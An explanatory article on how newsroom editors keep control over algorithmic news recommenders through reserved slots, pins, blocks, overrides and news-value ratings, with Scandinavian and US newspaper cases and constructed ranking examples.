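# How human editors keep control of algorithmic news selection

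## How software came to arrange the news page

A news recommender system is software that selects and orders news articles for readers. Some produce one order for everybody, while others personalise, using data about readers to show them different articles or a different order. News sites use recommenders on front pages, in apps and newsletters, and in the boxes of further reading under articles.

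Editors used to select and arrange the news by hand. Many newsrooms that now use software for this still want a say in the result, so they reserve some positions on the page for editors to fill, overrule the software's ranking, attach their own judgements to articles as data, or limit which articles the software can pick from. Some of these arrangements give editors real influence over what people read, but others may give them little, and telling which is which takes some knowledge of how the software builds a page.

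### The job of a front-page editor

A front-page editor chooses which articles appear on the page, in what order and at what size, and revises those choices through the day. There are always more articles than the page can hold. The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page at a time, as Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, explained in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024).

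Editors use layout to show readers what they consider important. *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (Spangher, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists the signals: position (higher and further left means more important), size, and graphics such as photographs. Senior editors and designers at the Times used to settle the next day's printed front page in a daily Page One meeting, and homepage meetings later grew out of those meetings.

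Editors' choices in these layouts are regular enough for a model to learn some of them. Spangher and colleagues gathered about 363,000 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages between 2019 and 2024, and trained models to predict which of two articles an outlet's editors would place more prominently. For the Times, the best model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.7 against human judgements. Fox News and the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones cover rather different topics, but their preferences were among the most strongly correlated in the study. This fits the idea that editors share some professional standards across political lines.

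Journalism scholars call the choosing gatekeeping. Their word for the effect of prominence is agenda-setting: audiences come to see the topics that news media present prominently as the more relevant ones, as Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2021), in *When Algorithms Recommend What's New(s)*, put it. (The tools that Cools and colleagues studied also go by the name of news recommenders, but they suggest stories to reporters and do not arrange the reader's page.)

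Order alone has a large effect on what people click. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) had 370 people in the United States pick one article from a randomly ordered list of ten on each of four political topics. In the round that also displayed likes and shares, articles at the top drew 17.8% of the clicks and articles at the bottom 7.8%. By their model, moving an article from the bottom to the top typically raises its chance of a click by 141% to 162%. The direction of the effect very likely carries over to a newspaper's front page, but the exact figures probably do not, because the lists looked like a social media feed, everyone had to choose something, and the effect of rank was not statistically significant on climate change.

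A story's click count depends partly on where it appeared on the page. Software that learns from clicks therefore learns partly from earlier placements, whether an editor or the software chose them, unless its builders correct for this.

Readers of a printed newspaper all saw the stories in the same order. Schibsted (2023), the media group that owns the Norwegian daily Aftenposten, pointed out that a printed paper stayed the same for 24 hours, whereas someone who reads online at 11 a.m. and someone who reads at 3 p.m. now see completely different front pages. This can happen even when editors arrange the page entirely by hand.

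The first attempts at personal news pages relied on readers to state their interests. In the early 2000s, according to *Recommending news in traditional media companies* (Gulla, Svendsen and colleagues, 2021), readers who did so received matching newsletters, feeds or text messages. Later systems infer interests from what someone reads, how far they scroll and how long they stay. The Times has used algorithms to recommend content since 2011, and Nieman Lab's *All the news that's fit for you* (2017) covered its experiments with personalisation. But for years its home page carried only one or two algorithmic modules, fairly low down. By October 2024, algorithms helped to fill nearly half of the page.

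### From candidate list to page

The Times system is a convenient guide to how a recommender works, because Yang described it step by step.

The software starts from a candidate list, the set of articles it can choose from. Times editors either compile the list by hand or set rules for a query that fills it automatically. Each module (a block of stories on the page) has its own list.

The list usually holds more articles than the page has room for, so the software gives each candidate a ranking score and sorts by it. A common score is the predicted click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the page displayed it. The Times often uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns from readers' responses which articles engage them and adapts its choices to information about each reader, such as reading history or location.

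Finally, the software adjusts the selection by applying editorial rules, which are fixed instructions agreed with editors. Engineers often call them business rules. At the Times, such rules push down stories that a reader has already read or has seen a certain number of times. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, and 12 brought up rules of this kind. One described a cut-off for weather stories, which expire faster than most.

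Page layout also adds emphasis to stories. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an earlier Times system could display more than 160 layout combinations, with subtle differences in labels and typography to signal importance.

A constructed example makes the effect of the score easier to see. Take a front page with six positions and eight candidate stories, for which the software predicts these click-through rates:

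| Order by clicks | Story | Predicted click-through rate | On the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football transfer | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2 | Celebrity divorce | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | Cabin prices | 0.07 | Yes |
| 4 | Recipe | 0.06 | Yes |
| 5 | Local crime | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | Storm warning | 0.04 | Yes |
| 7 | Budget vote | 0.03 | No |
| 8 | Surveillance ruling | 0.02 | No |

Ranking by clicks drops the budget vote and the surveillance ruling, which many editors would want near the top. The ranking is working as designed, because this selection gets more clicks. If every reader sees all six positions, and position makes no difference, the page gets 0.39 clicks per reader, compared with 0.33 if those two stories replace the recipe and the local crime story. The storm warning takes the last place ahead of the budget vote by only one click per hundred displays, and a real prediction could easily be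 off by that much.

### Four types of recommender

The score can come from methods other than a simple click forecast. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026) sort news recommenders into four broad groups in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, and each group tends to have different problems when used for news.

Popularity-based systems, such as the "most read" box on many news sites, rank articles by how many people have read them. They need no data about individual readers, but anyone who can generate artificial clicks can manipulate them. They also rely on the doubtful assumption that the most popular stories matter most to society. The choice of counting period affects the ranking too. An engineer told Kareem and colleagues that at four in the afternoon, yesterday's favourite will top a list that counts the last 24 hours.

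Collaborative filtering recommends articles that people with similar reading histories have read. It has difficulty with new articles because nobody has read them yet. According to Gulla and colleagues, it takes several hours to collect enough clicks, which is a long time for breaking news. They also cite an earlier finding that the method recommended entertainment stories to people who had never clicked on one, because so many similar readers had. The method works best with long reading histories, which most visitors do not provide. At Adresseavisen, a large Norwegian regional paper, subscribers made up only about 20% of the users in the logs.

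Some systems recommend articles that resemble what a person has read before or is reading now, judged by topic, wording or the names in them. Bastian and colleagues call this semantic filtering. A new article can enter the ranking at once, but readers get more of the same, and the software sometimes links articles that no editor would. At one organisation in the interviews by Kareem and colleagues, the recommender paired a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York with an item about Holocaust Memorial Day because the texts were similar. The editorial staff objected that the pairing might be inappropriate.

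Hybrid systems combine these methods, for instance by taking a weighted average of a score based on similar readers and one based on similar content. Gulla and colleagues describe a hybrid at the Washington Post that used both methods and also sorted stories and readers into 130 news categories. Combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each, but it also gives an editor more weights to understand.

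### Where an editor can act

Each step of the process gives editors an opening, and the openings differ in what they can achieve.

Editors can change the candidate list. If they remove the celebrity divorce from the eight stories, every story below it moves up a place and the budget vote gets onto the page, but the surveillance ruling still doesn't. Newsrooms can also build protected pools, which are lists of approved articles from which the software must choose.

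An editor can also change the data about an article. At the Times, editors may rank the stories in a pool by importance, or the software may estimate importance from how long a story has held a prominent place on the home page. In other newsrooms, journalists rate an article's news value (its importance) and its lifetime (how long it will stay relevant). This data affects the ranking only if the score gives it weight. If a system sorts only by predicted clicks, the surveillance ruling would stay in eighth place even if an editor marked it as the most important story of the year.

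This makes the scoring and its goal a matter for editors too. Bastian and colleagues divide the design of such an algorithm into choices about which features of readers and articles to consider, which mathematical model should weigh them, and what to optimise for. The goal might be clicks, perhaps with subscriptions in view, or better-informed citizens, if that can be measured. Changing the goal can reorder a page even when the articles stay the same. Suppose that people who open the surveillance ruling stay for four minutes, and people who open the celebrity divorce stay for thirty seconds. Multiplying the chance of a click by the reading time, the ruling scores 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 seconds per display and the divorce 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 seconds, so the ruling ranks higher. According to Gulla and colleagues, Scandinavian newspapers often prefer reading time to clicks because it seems to be a better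 guide to who will subscribe.

Editors seldom have direct access to the scoring. Bastian and colleagues note that individual journalists have little influence on the design of these tools unless their organisation sets up ways to take in their feedback. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) describes a research prototype that would give editors access to the scoring. It learns from logs of what readers saw and clicked, and expresses the patterns as readable rules, which editors could rewrite or make stricter by adjusting a threshold. By contrast, one organisation in the study by Kareem and colleagues bought a ready-made recommender and uses rules to filter and re-rank its output.

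Finally, an editor can act on the finished page by pinning an article, which holds it in a chosen position whatever its score, or by reserving a slot that only editors can fill. This is the most certain method for the article concerned, but it has side effects. If an editor puts the surveillance ruling at the top of the example page by hand, the software fills the other five positions with the highest-scoring articles, so the page keeps the celebrity divorce and loses the storm warning.

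### Whose control

Editorial control here means the newsroom's ability to decide, by its own professional judgement, what readers see and how prominently. People also use "control over news algorithms" to mean other things, usually readers' control over their own feeds or platforms' control over publishers.

Reader control can work against editorial control, because a reader who switches off politics may miss the budget vote. A data scientist told Kareem and colleagues that every news site had tried giving readers full control over their selection and had then dropped it, because it made it harder for the newsroom to push a story it thought important. "Every" is surely too strong, since another organisation in the same study lets readers filter articles by interest.

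Readers may not use the controls much. Gulla and colleagues report that when the Norwegian local paper iTromsø personalised its whole mobile front page in 2015, only 0.9% of readers turned the personalisation off and 3.5% looked at the paper's record of their reading. Low use doesn't mean readers are content with personalisation. In a survey of more than 38,000 people in 19 European countries, which Gulla and colleagues also cite, about 56% worried that personalised news would make them miss important information. An off switch that hardly anyone uses does little to address that worry, and it gives editors no control over what the other 99% see.

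Platform control concerns how articles are handled outside the publisher's own site. Google News draws on more than 50,000 news sources and, according to Gulla and colleagues, ranks them with no editorial control and with an emphasis on click rates and advertising revenue. A newspaper can fully control its own front page and still have no control over its place in Google News. CJR saw newsrooms' own curation algorithms as an assertion of independence because they reduce reliance on algorithms from companies outside journalism. That is a fair point, but independence from Google does not determine who inside the newspaper decides what its algorithm does.

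### How widely newsrooms use recommenders

The best count of how many newspapers use news recommenders dates from December 2020 and January 2021, when Lynge Asbjørn Møller of Aarhus University questioned representatives of all 19 national dailies in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, in interviews and in one case by email. *Recommended for You* (Møller, 2021) reports that 17 used recommenders and 14 personalised. Most were still experimenting. The newspapers hoped to make the site more relevant to each reader, find an audience for articles that would otherwise go unread, sell subscriptions and free journalists from routine tasks.

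Losing editorial control was a significant worry for newspapers, especially those that relied on advertising and considered their hand-edited front page too valuable to automate. A majority also feared that the algorithms would interfere with journalistic priorities, create filter bubbles and amplify only what was already popular. Over a third of the newspapers had taken precautions, such as protecting the top stories or giving the recommender a safe pool of articles to promote. A quarter of the recommender systems accepted editors' input on how important a story was to the public.

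By the same figures, three quarters of the systems had no such input, even though staff at the newspapers said they cared about it. Some of those papers had kept the software away from the parts of the site that mattered most to them. *Recommended for you* (2022), Møller's journal article on the same interviews, describes keeping traditional control over certain parts as one of two strategies. The other was to build editorial control into the systems. Møller spoke mainly to people responsible for introducing the technology, and warned that the rest of the newsroom might see things differently.

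Newer figures come from different kinds of sample, so they can't be compared with this count to show a trend. Seven of the nine organisations in the 2026 study by Kareem and colleagues use some personalisation on their website, in an app or in a newsletter. The nine include the BBC, Der Spiegel, the Los Angeles Times and Schibsted, but the researchers recruited through their own network, which may well favour organisations interested in recommenders. One organisation had recently removed personalisation after six months. Its engineer mentioned the problem of echo chambers, said that personalisation went against the organisation's ethos, and described the present site as a newspaper that looks the same to everybody.

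*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*, by Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, reports a far lower figure for the United Kingdom. Only 4% of journalists said their main outlet used AI for personalised recommendations, and 2% said it did so for page layout. The survey, published by the Reuters Institute, ran from August to November 2024 with a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists, and it defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation. These are percentages of journalists who had noticed the practice, not of outlets that had adopted it. A few specialists usually run recommendations centrally, and 28% of respondents did not know whether their outlet used AI for specific tasks. The 4% may partly reflect low adoption, but low visibility probably contributes too. Low visibility is a problem for editorial control, because journalists can hardly steer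 a system they have not noticed.

The clearer change since Møller's interviews is that some publishers let software arrange more of the page. Norwegian news media have been eager to experiment with personalised front pages, according to *Norway*, a country page in the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report. In the United States, Newsweek announced in December 2025 that it would customise its homepage for every visitor, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026*. However, the features Digiday lists are local weather, a news briefing and stocks, rather than a personal selection of stories.

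Amedia, a Norwegian group with more than 120 brands, has gone further. Its award entry *Trusting the machine*, a 2026 finalist at the news media association INMA, describes fully automated front pages, where an algorithm sorts every position that no editor has pinned. The newspaper Tønsbergs Blad tried these pages first, and they are part of a set of tools that Amedia is extending to more of its newsrooms.

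## Reserved positions and manual override

Editors can directly overrule a recommender in four main ways. They can pin an article, reserve a slot, block an article, or take over the top of the page in an emergency. Pinning remains possible even on Amedia's fully automated front pages. The methods differ in how much of the page they leave for the software to fill and in the problems they cause when an editor forgets about them.

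### Four ways to overrule the ranking

The software skips any slot reserved for editors, sorts the remaining candidates and puts them in the open positions. It also needs a rule against repeats, or the lead story could appear again lower on the page. *Empowering Editors* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues) reports that the algorithm at VG, Norway's largest news website, cannot select an article that an editor has already placed. A reserved slot is permanent, so editors don't have to remove it later, but they do have to keep changing the story in it. If they don't, yesterday's lead stays at the top for every reader while the software refreshes everything below.

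A pinned article keeps its position until somebody removes the pin, and the software fills the positions around it. If an editor pins the storm warning in third place on the example page, the football transfer and the celebrity divorce stay above it, and the cabin prices, the recipe and the local crime story follow. The main difference from a reserved slot is that the software fills the position again once the pin is removed, whereas a reserved slot stays closed to it even when no editor is at work.

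A forgotten pin is easy to miss in the middle of a ranked list. Even after someone removes the pin, the clicks the story collected there can help it rank higher.

A block takes an article off the page, and the software fills the gap with the next candidate. On the example page, blocking the celebrity divorce story lowers expected clicks per visit from 0.39 to 0.34. If an editor blocks a story because of a serious error, and the newsroom corrects the error but forgets to lift the block, the corrected story stays off the front page. This is probably the hardest of these mistakes to catch, because editors can't see what is missing from the page.

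Some systems offer a milder control, the boost, which improves a story's chances but doesn't guarantee it a place. Arc XP (2026), a technology company that grew out of the Washington Post, launched a product in September that lets editors pin, boost or bury any story. Amedia has a similar tool for boosting stories its newsrooms consider critical.

When news breaks, an editor can use an emergency override to put the story at the top of the page immediately, whatever the usual layout, and may clear the positions around it for related coverage. The software then has fewer positions to fill, so the stories with the lowest scores drop off the page. Bastian and colleagues call this kind of override a prime example of the influence that journalists may want over a ranking. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar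 power at Aftenposten, where editors can override the rules that journalists and data scientists define for placing articles together. If an editor forgets to end an emergency override, the page may keep showing outdated stories, such as warnings about a storm that has already passed.

An expiry time on each instruction would limit most of these mistakes, but a pin may then lapse while the story is still important. When a reserved slot expires, it also needs a fallback, which in practice means letting the software fill it.

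### How Schibsted's newspapers divide the page

Schibsted has used algorithms to rank front pages since 2019, except for the first six items, which editors select by hand. Bastian and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the media researcher Marianne Borchgrevink-Brækhus for this. The ranking below those six items combined clicks, subscription sales and the news values that journalists had assigned, so journalists influenced that part of the page too. This arrangement can't apply to every publication in the group, because editors at Schibsted's VG still assembled most of their front page by hand in 2023.

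Borchgrevink-Brækhus examined how algorithms arranged the front pages of two Norwegian online newspapers and how journalists and developers experienced the new technology, according to the University of Bergen's profile *Marianne Borchgrevink-Brækhus*. The resulting article won a Norwegian media journal's prize for research paper of the year. The prize committee, quoted in the University of Bergen's *Article on algorithm-driven front pages wins prize*, wrote that public debate revolves around the idea that algorithms undermine editorial judgement and weaken the common agenda. It presented the article as an attempt to get beyond this view and examine how algorithms structure a page. Six hand-picked items partly address the concern about a common agenda, since everyone who opens the page at the same moment sees the same six.

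Accounts differ on how many articles editors hand-pick for Aftenposten's own page. Schibsted (2023) reported that in December 2023 editors filled the top five or six positions by hand and could pin other stories further down. Holzleitner and colleagues, who report an experiment on the page from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, describe four hand-picked articles at the top and three or four more in varying positions. Software chose up to 90% of the articles. Christoph Schmitz, a product manager at Schibsted, co-wrote both accounts, and they cover some of the same weeks, so the numbers may differ only because the articles were counted differently.

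By 2025 the number seemed to be lower still. In The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025), the Schibsted data analyst Hanna Lind Jørgensen said that editors keep control of certain positions, "such as the top three slots", and that personalised positions make up over 90% of the page. Her "such as" means there may be other locked positions, so the quote doesn't establish that the number fell from six to three. The paper by Holzleitner and colleagues still gave the number as four, plus the three or four further down, when a journal published it in May 2026.

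Aftenposten's editors have kept a few positions at the top of the front page, while the ranking below them has become much more personalised. Before the newspaper began experimenting with personalisation in 2023, its ranking did not account for each reader's likely interests. Subscribers with enough reading history now get recommendations from collaborative filtering. GXpress' *Filtered content for you… even if you're in a minority* (2025) describes the result as a front page for each reader.

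VG has divided its page almost the other way round. In the June 2023 data that Klimashevskaia and colleagues used to compare clicks on editors' and algorithms' choices, editors filled most of the page and the software filled a limited share. Editors typically reserved the first three rows for free hard news, meaning the most important current events. The algorithm could choose only paywalled articles on softer subjects, such as sport and entertainment, and ranked them by how likely they were to persuade someone to subscribe.

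VG's front page editor, Knut Arne Hansen, says in *Mastering frontpage engagement* (Gupta, 2024) that the newsroom's primary rule is to give breaking news precedence. The editors aim for about half news and a fifth premium content, with the rest going to subjects such as food, fashion and technology. At the time, VG was trying to tailor the bottom 40% of the page to different readers. If it has since tailored only that part, its editors still control a far larger share of the page than Aftenposten's do. However, these accounts are from 2023 and the start of 2024, and the division between editors and algorithms may well have changed.

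The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK raised the personalised part of its front page from about 20% to 40% for logged-in users, according to *NRK dobler andelen personalisert innhold på forsiden* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). The software picks those stories from lists that editors control. Vegard Røneid Erikstad, a strategic adviser at NRK, expects this to become the broadcaster's main way of publishing. Newsrooms that have automated nearly everything else often still choose the lead story themselves. Canada's The Globe and Mail has an almost entirely algorithm-driven page, but editors always choose the top three stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Personalised news*.

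### What two reserved slots cost in clicks

The example page can show what editors give up by reserving positions. Suppose they reserve the top two for the budget vote and the storm warning, and let the software fill the other four with the highest-scoring stories that remain.

| Position | Ranked by clicks | With two reserved slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football transfer, 0.09 | Budget vote, 0.03 (reserved) |
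| 2 | Celebrity divorce, 0.08 | Storm warning, 0.04 (reserved) |
| 3 | Cabin prices, 0.07 | Football transfer, 0.09 |
| 4 | Recipe, 0.06 | Celebrity divorce, 0.08 |
| 5 | Local crime, 0.05 | Cabin prices, 0.07 |
| 6 | Storm warning, 0.04 | Recipe, 0.06 |
| Expected clicks per visit | 0.39 | 0.37 |

If position makes no difference to clicks, the page loses 0.02 clicks per visit, or about 5%. The whole loss comes from replacing the local crime story with the budget vote. Reserving a slot for the storm warning loses no clicks, because the software had already chosen that story and the editors only moved it up. A reserved slot therefore reduces clicks only when the editors choose a story the software would not have chosen, and there would be little point in reserving it if they never did.

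Position affects clicks on a real page, so a calculation that ignores it will usually underestimate the clicks lost by reserving the top slots. Suppose the top position gets 1.5 times the average number of clicks, and each position below it gets 0.2 less, down to 0.5 at the bottom. Ranking by clicks then yields about 0.43 clicks per visit, and the page with two reserved slots yields about 0.35, a loss of roughly 18%. Putting the storm warning fifth and the budget vote sixth would reduce the loss to about 3%, but the stories would lose the prominence the slots were reserved to give them. These multipliers are invented, and a newsroom would have to measure its own.

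Clicks on a single visit are also a narrow measure of what the newspaper loses. A subscriber who misses the storm warning and later finds out may think less of the newspaper, and neither total in the table would reflect that.

### Reasons to keep the top by hand

The main argument for reserving the top positions for hand-picked stories is that readers then share knowledge of the main news. Schibsted's product managers asked how people with very different habits could all see the same top stories, and how to keep someone with no interest in football from seeing article after article about the striker Erling Haaland while missing other major news. Hand-picked positions help because a person's reading history can't displace the stories in them.

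The newspaper's identity is another reason. In 2022, 91% of VG's traffic came from its front page, so most readers encounter the paper there.

Reserved slots also help with accountability. If readers complain about a lead story, the editor who chose it can explain why. It is much harder to explain why collaborative filtering recommended an article because, as the product managers pointed out, the method compares reading patterns across articles and uses no information about their subject matter. An editor could say only that people with similar reading habits had clicked on it.

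### Objections

One objection is that reserved positions protect very few stories. In *Front Page Reinvented* (Winsnes), Aftenposten's development editor described an earlier design that showed each user 62 stories. Six hand-picked items would be just under 10% of that page, and three would be about 5%.

However, few readers see the whole page. Winsnes sketched two typical users. Frode visits twice a week and sees 15 headlines, while Anna visits 20 times and sees 300. Frode therefore sees seven or eight headlines per visit, and Anna sees 15. If both start at the top each time, six hand-picked positions make up about 80% of what Frode sees and 40% of what Anna sees. With three positions, the shares fall to 40% and 20%. The cut from six to three, if it happened, would matter much more than those positions' share of the page suggests, particularly for people who visit rarely.

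Reserved positions can be repetitive for frequent visitors. Aftenposten's software replaces articles that a user has already read or seen a certain number of times, but it presumably can't do this in positions that only editors control, so Anna may see the same lead story on several visits in one day. If the editors change the top stories often to keep them fresh for Anna, only people who visit at about the same time will see the same ones, and Frode is more likely to miss something important.

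Staff time is a serious constraint, especially for local papers. Two people manage VG's front page. Keeping two people at that desk around the clock would take 336 working hours a week, or about nine full-time jobs at 37.5 hours each. That is hard to imagine at Avisa Nordland, an Amedia newspaper that cut its editorial staff as its revenue fell by 33% between 2012 and 2024. Amedia argues that automating the page frees journalists for other work, such as adapting stories for social media, and Winsnes likewise counted the removal of old manual routines among the gains at Aftenposten. Both accounts are award entries, so they emphasize the benefits, but the staffing calculation supports them.

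The last objection to reserving the top positions is that the software still controls the rest of the page, unless editors influence the ranking in some other way. Schibsted's product managers say that a high news value will lift a major story even for a reader with no interest in the subject, so someone who mostly reads about football would still see an invasion of Ukraine at the top, and a politics enthusiast would find out if Norway beat Brazil. If the ratings work that well, reserved slots are a second layer of protection for the biggest stories.

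Pins and blocks can correct individual mistakes further down the page, but only if an editor notices them. Personalisation makes mistakes harder to notice, because an editor sees only one of thousands of versions of the page. Amedia found that it had underestimated how much information front-page editors needed when they gave up control. It built dashboards and browser plug-ins that show live information, and when Tønsbergs Blad first tried fully automated pages, the product team kept in touch with the editors minute by minute. Feedback from newsrooms helped Amedia remove some of what it calls the "stranger side effects" almost immediately. Without that kind of support, editors may not know when to override the algorithm.

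### A major story at two in the morning

Reserved slots work least well when nobody is there to fill them. Suppose a major story breaks at two in the morning. A night-shift reporter publishes an article and gives it the highest possible news value, but no front-page editor is on duty until six.

The formula that Aftenposten used in its experiment gives an idea of what would happen. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, the software gave each article four scores from 0 to 100 and combined them in a weighted average:

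- popularity, meaning clicks within a recent period (40%);
- recency, which combines publication time with the journalist's news value (20%);
- performance, meaning the click-through rate on the front page (20%);
- personal relevance to the reader (20%).

A new article has no clicks. If its missing scores count as zero, its full marks for recency give it a total of 20 out of 100. An older article with a popularity score of 60 and zeros elsewhere would get 24 and rank above it. A working system may well score new articles higher, for instance by estimating the missing scores. With these weights, though, a top news value alone would not put a story at the top of the ranking in its first minutes.

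Clicks could then move the story up fairly fast. With full marks for popularity and performance, it would reach 80 without any personal score. The personal score would take longer, because the system retrained its model only every three hours, on articles with at least 100 clicks from subscribers. If the last training run was at two o'clock, the story could get a personal score at five at the earliest, or at eight if it had fewer than 100 of those clicks by five.

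Even if the biggest news of the night scored 100, it could rank no higher than fifth, because the four reserved positions at the top would still hold the articles that an Aftenposten editor chose the evening before. It might not appear at all, because editors also decide by hand which articles the software may rank, and someone would have to add it.

A page that relies on pins, like the fully automated ones at Amedia, does better here. If no editor has pinned anything at the top, the story can climb to first place. But Amedia's software optimises for consumption, so how far the story climbs depends on how many people click. An explosion would probably rise quickly, while a court ruling on surveillance published at the same hour might sit near the bottom until morning. VG's rule that breaking news takes precedence has a different weakness, because an editor has to be at work to apply it.

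The simplest remedy is to let the night reporter or someone on call use the emergency override. If that is impossible, the newsroom could automatically open the first reserved slot to any article with the highest news value when no editor has changed the page for, say, an hour. The major story would then reach the top within the hour. However, a tired reporter might rate a minor story too highly, and it would then lead the page for every reader until six.

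## Journalists' ratings and tags as input to the ranking

A pin fixes one article in one position. When a journalist rates an article's importance, the software can use that rating every time it builds a page, for every reader, until the article leaves the candidate list. The journalist rates the article once, usually just before publication, and never sees most of the pages the rating changes. Only a quarter of the recommender systems that Møller mapped accepted such input, but a few Scandinavian newsrooms have made it central to their ranking.

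### News value and lifetime

The Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet, another Schibsted newspaper, began rating its news for an algorithm in 2015. Storybench's *Meet the Swedish newspaper editor who put an algorithm in charge* describes how reporters and editors give each finished story a news value from 1 to 5 and a lifetime of short, medium or long. The algorithm turns the two ratings into a score that determines the story's place on the homepage. The score can also depend on what readers do, including how often they click, how long they stay and how many go on to subscribe.

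The staff first had to agree on what the ratings meant. Fredric Karén, then the editor-in-chief, recalled in an article for Schibsted's annual Future Report that journalists sat round a table with Post-it notes and discussed how much a piece of news weighed. They gave a 4% fall in the stock market 3.5, a proposal by the prime minister for more CCTV cameras in central Stockholm 4.0, and the opening of a Strindberg play 2.5. They could easily tell a terror attack from a traffic accident without casualties, but found "the news in the middle" hard to rate. They probably used half points because whole numbers were too coarse for these stories.

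Karén credited the algorithm with much of the paper's financial recovery. The newsroom also shrank and outsourced much of its print production in those years, so the recovery is weak evidence that the ratings were good.

Aftenposten's journalists set the same two ratings, news value and lifetime. In the earlier design that Winsnes presented, the software sorted stories into separate feeds and then merged them in what the newspaper called a blender. News value and publication time determined the order of the feed for fresh and important news. The feed for subscriber-only articles depended on conversion rates, reading time and personal relevance, and the feed for popular and niche stories depended on popularity and personal relevance. The blender's formula used news value, lifetime, publication time, personal relevance, traffic and conversion rates. Aftenposten reported up to 10% more reading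 from the new front page, but it changed so much at once that the ratings' contribution cannot be determined.

Journalists could still assign a news value to each article in 2025, according to The Fix.

It is harder to establish how much the rating counts. Schibsted's product managers gave assurance that major news reaches uninterested readers because the editorial signals carry "significant weight". But in the formula from Aftenposten's experiment that same winter, news value was only part of the 20% for recency, while 60% depended on clicks from readers in general. An invasion would score well under that formula because nearly everyone clicks on it, but a court ruling that few people open would lose most of that 60%, whatever its news value. The managers' assurance is therefore much more reliable for important stories that are also popular.

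### Ratings and tags

Journalists also tag articles by subject or location, such as "football" or "Stockholm". Svenska Dagbladet used story tags to group related articles on its site and to generate newsletters, for instance on the US election.

A high news value raises an article for every reader, while a topic tag may raise it for some and lower it for others, because the software uses the tag to match the article to particular readers. An editor who wants everyone to see the surveillance ruling gains little by tagging it "politics", and may lower it for people who avoid politics.

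Tags are easier to check than ratings, since two journalists will usually agree on whether a story took place in Stockholm. But tagging can still go wrong. Schibsted's product managers pointed out that an article about Erling Haaland can be about football, celebrities, economics and tax policy at once. If the newsroom tags it only as football, a reader who follows tax policy may never see it.

Their remedy was collaborative filtering, which fixes the missed match but also means that a journalist's description of a story no longer affects who gets it. On a page ranked this way, news value and lifetime are the main editorial data left in the ranking. Tags are still necessary for editorial rules, because a maximum age for weather stories works only if the software can identify them.

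### What a rating does to the order

A simple formula shows how a rating and a click forecast can work together. It is a constructed example and no newspaper's own:

score = p + 0.10 × (v/5) × 0.5^(age/half-life)

Here p is the predicted click-through rate and v is the news value from 1 to 5. A story with the top news value gets a bonus of 0.10 at publication. The bonus has a half-life of 6 hours if the journalist rated the story's lifetime as short, and 24 hours if they rated it as long.

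| Story | p | News value | Half-life | Age | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football transfer | 0.09 | 2 | 6 h | 12 h | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Surveillance ruling | 0.02 | 5 | 24 h | 12 h | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| Celebrity divorce | 0.08 | 1 | 6 h | 6 h | 0.010 | 0.090 |

The ruling would rank last of the three on clicks alone. The rating lifts it narrowly into second place. If the click forecasts stay the same, the divorce story overtakes it again in under an hour, because the ruling's larger bonus shrinks faster.

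On a personalised page, p varies by reader, but the bonus is the same for everyone. For a football fan with a predicted click-through rate of 0.20, the transfer story scores 0.21, well ahead of the ruling. For someone who almost never reads about football and has a rate of 0.01, the transfer story scores 0.02 and the ruling leads. The journalist who rated the ruling has moved it up on both pages without knowing anything about either reader.

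### Disagreement, inflation and forgotten ratings

If a different journalist had given the ruling a 3, its score would be about 0.062 and it would fall back to last place. Even a 4 would leave it last, with 0.077. Two competent journalists can easily differ by a point on a story in the middle of the scale, and here one point decides whether the ruling ranks above the divorce.

Ratings can also drift upwards, because reporters want people to read their work and lose nothing by giving it a 5. If all three stories get a 5, the divorce scores 0.130, the football transfer 0.115 and the ruling 0.091. The ruling is last again although its rating hasn't changed, and the newest story has gained the most. The order is the same if reporters are too cautious and all choose 3. A newsroom could limit the number of 5s per day, or adjust each desk's ratings for its usual average, but the adjustment would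 penalise a desk that had several big stories in one week.

Some ratings are right at publication but go out of date. If a journalist gave the storm warning, which has a predicted click-through rate of 0.04, a rating of 5 and a long lifetime, it would still score 0.111 twelve hours later, after the storm had passed, and would rank above all three stories in the table. With a short lifetime, its score would have dropped to 0.065. A sensible lifetime therefore offers some protection if journalists forget to lower a rating, which a pin without an expiry time does not.

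An article loses points over time even when its story grows. If a minister resigns the next morning over the surveillance ruling, the old article keeps losing points until somebody raises its rating or publishes a new article.

### Who chooses the weight

The 0.10 in the formula is also a choice, and engineers would usually enter it. With a weight of 0.09, the ruling scores 0.084 and drops behind the divorce. With 0.12, it scores 0.105 and passes the football transfer to take first place. A small change in the weight can affect the ranking as much as a journalist changing a rating, and it applies to every article on the site.

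The newsroom may not hear about a change that makes a 5 count for less. Karén wrote that Svenska Dagbladet had spent two years on tests and adjustments "without the editorial staff having had a clue about it". He meant this as praise, since journalists did not have to think about technical matters. The tests he listed included personalised content for particular groups of readers. He did not mention the weight of the news value, but staff who were unaware of two years of tests could presumably miss a change to it too.

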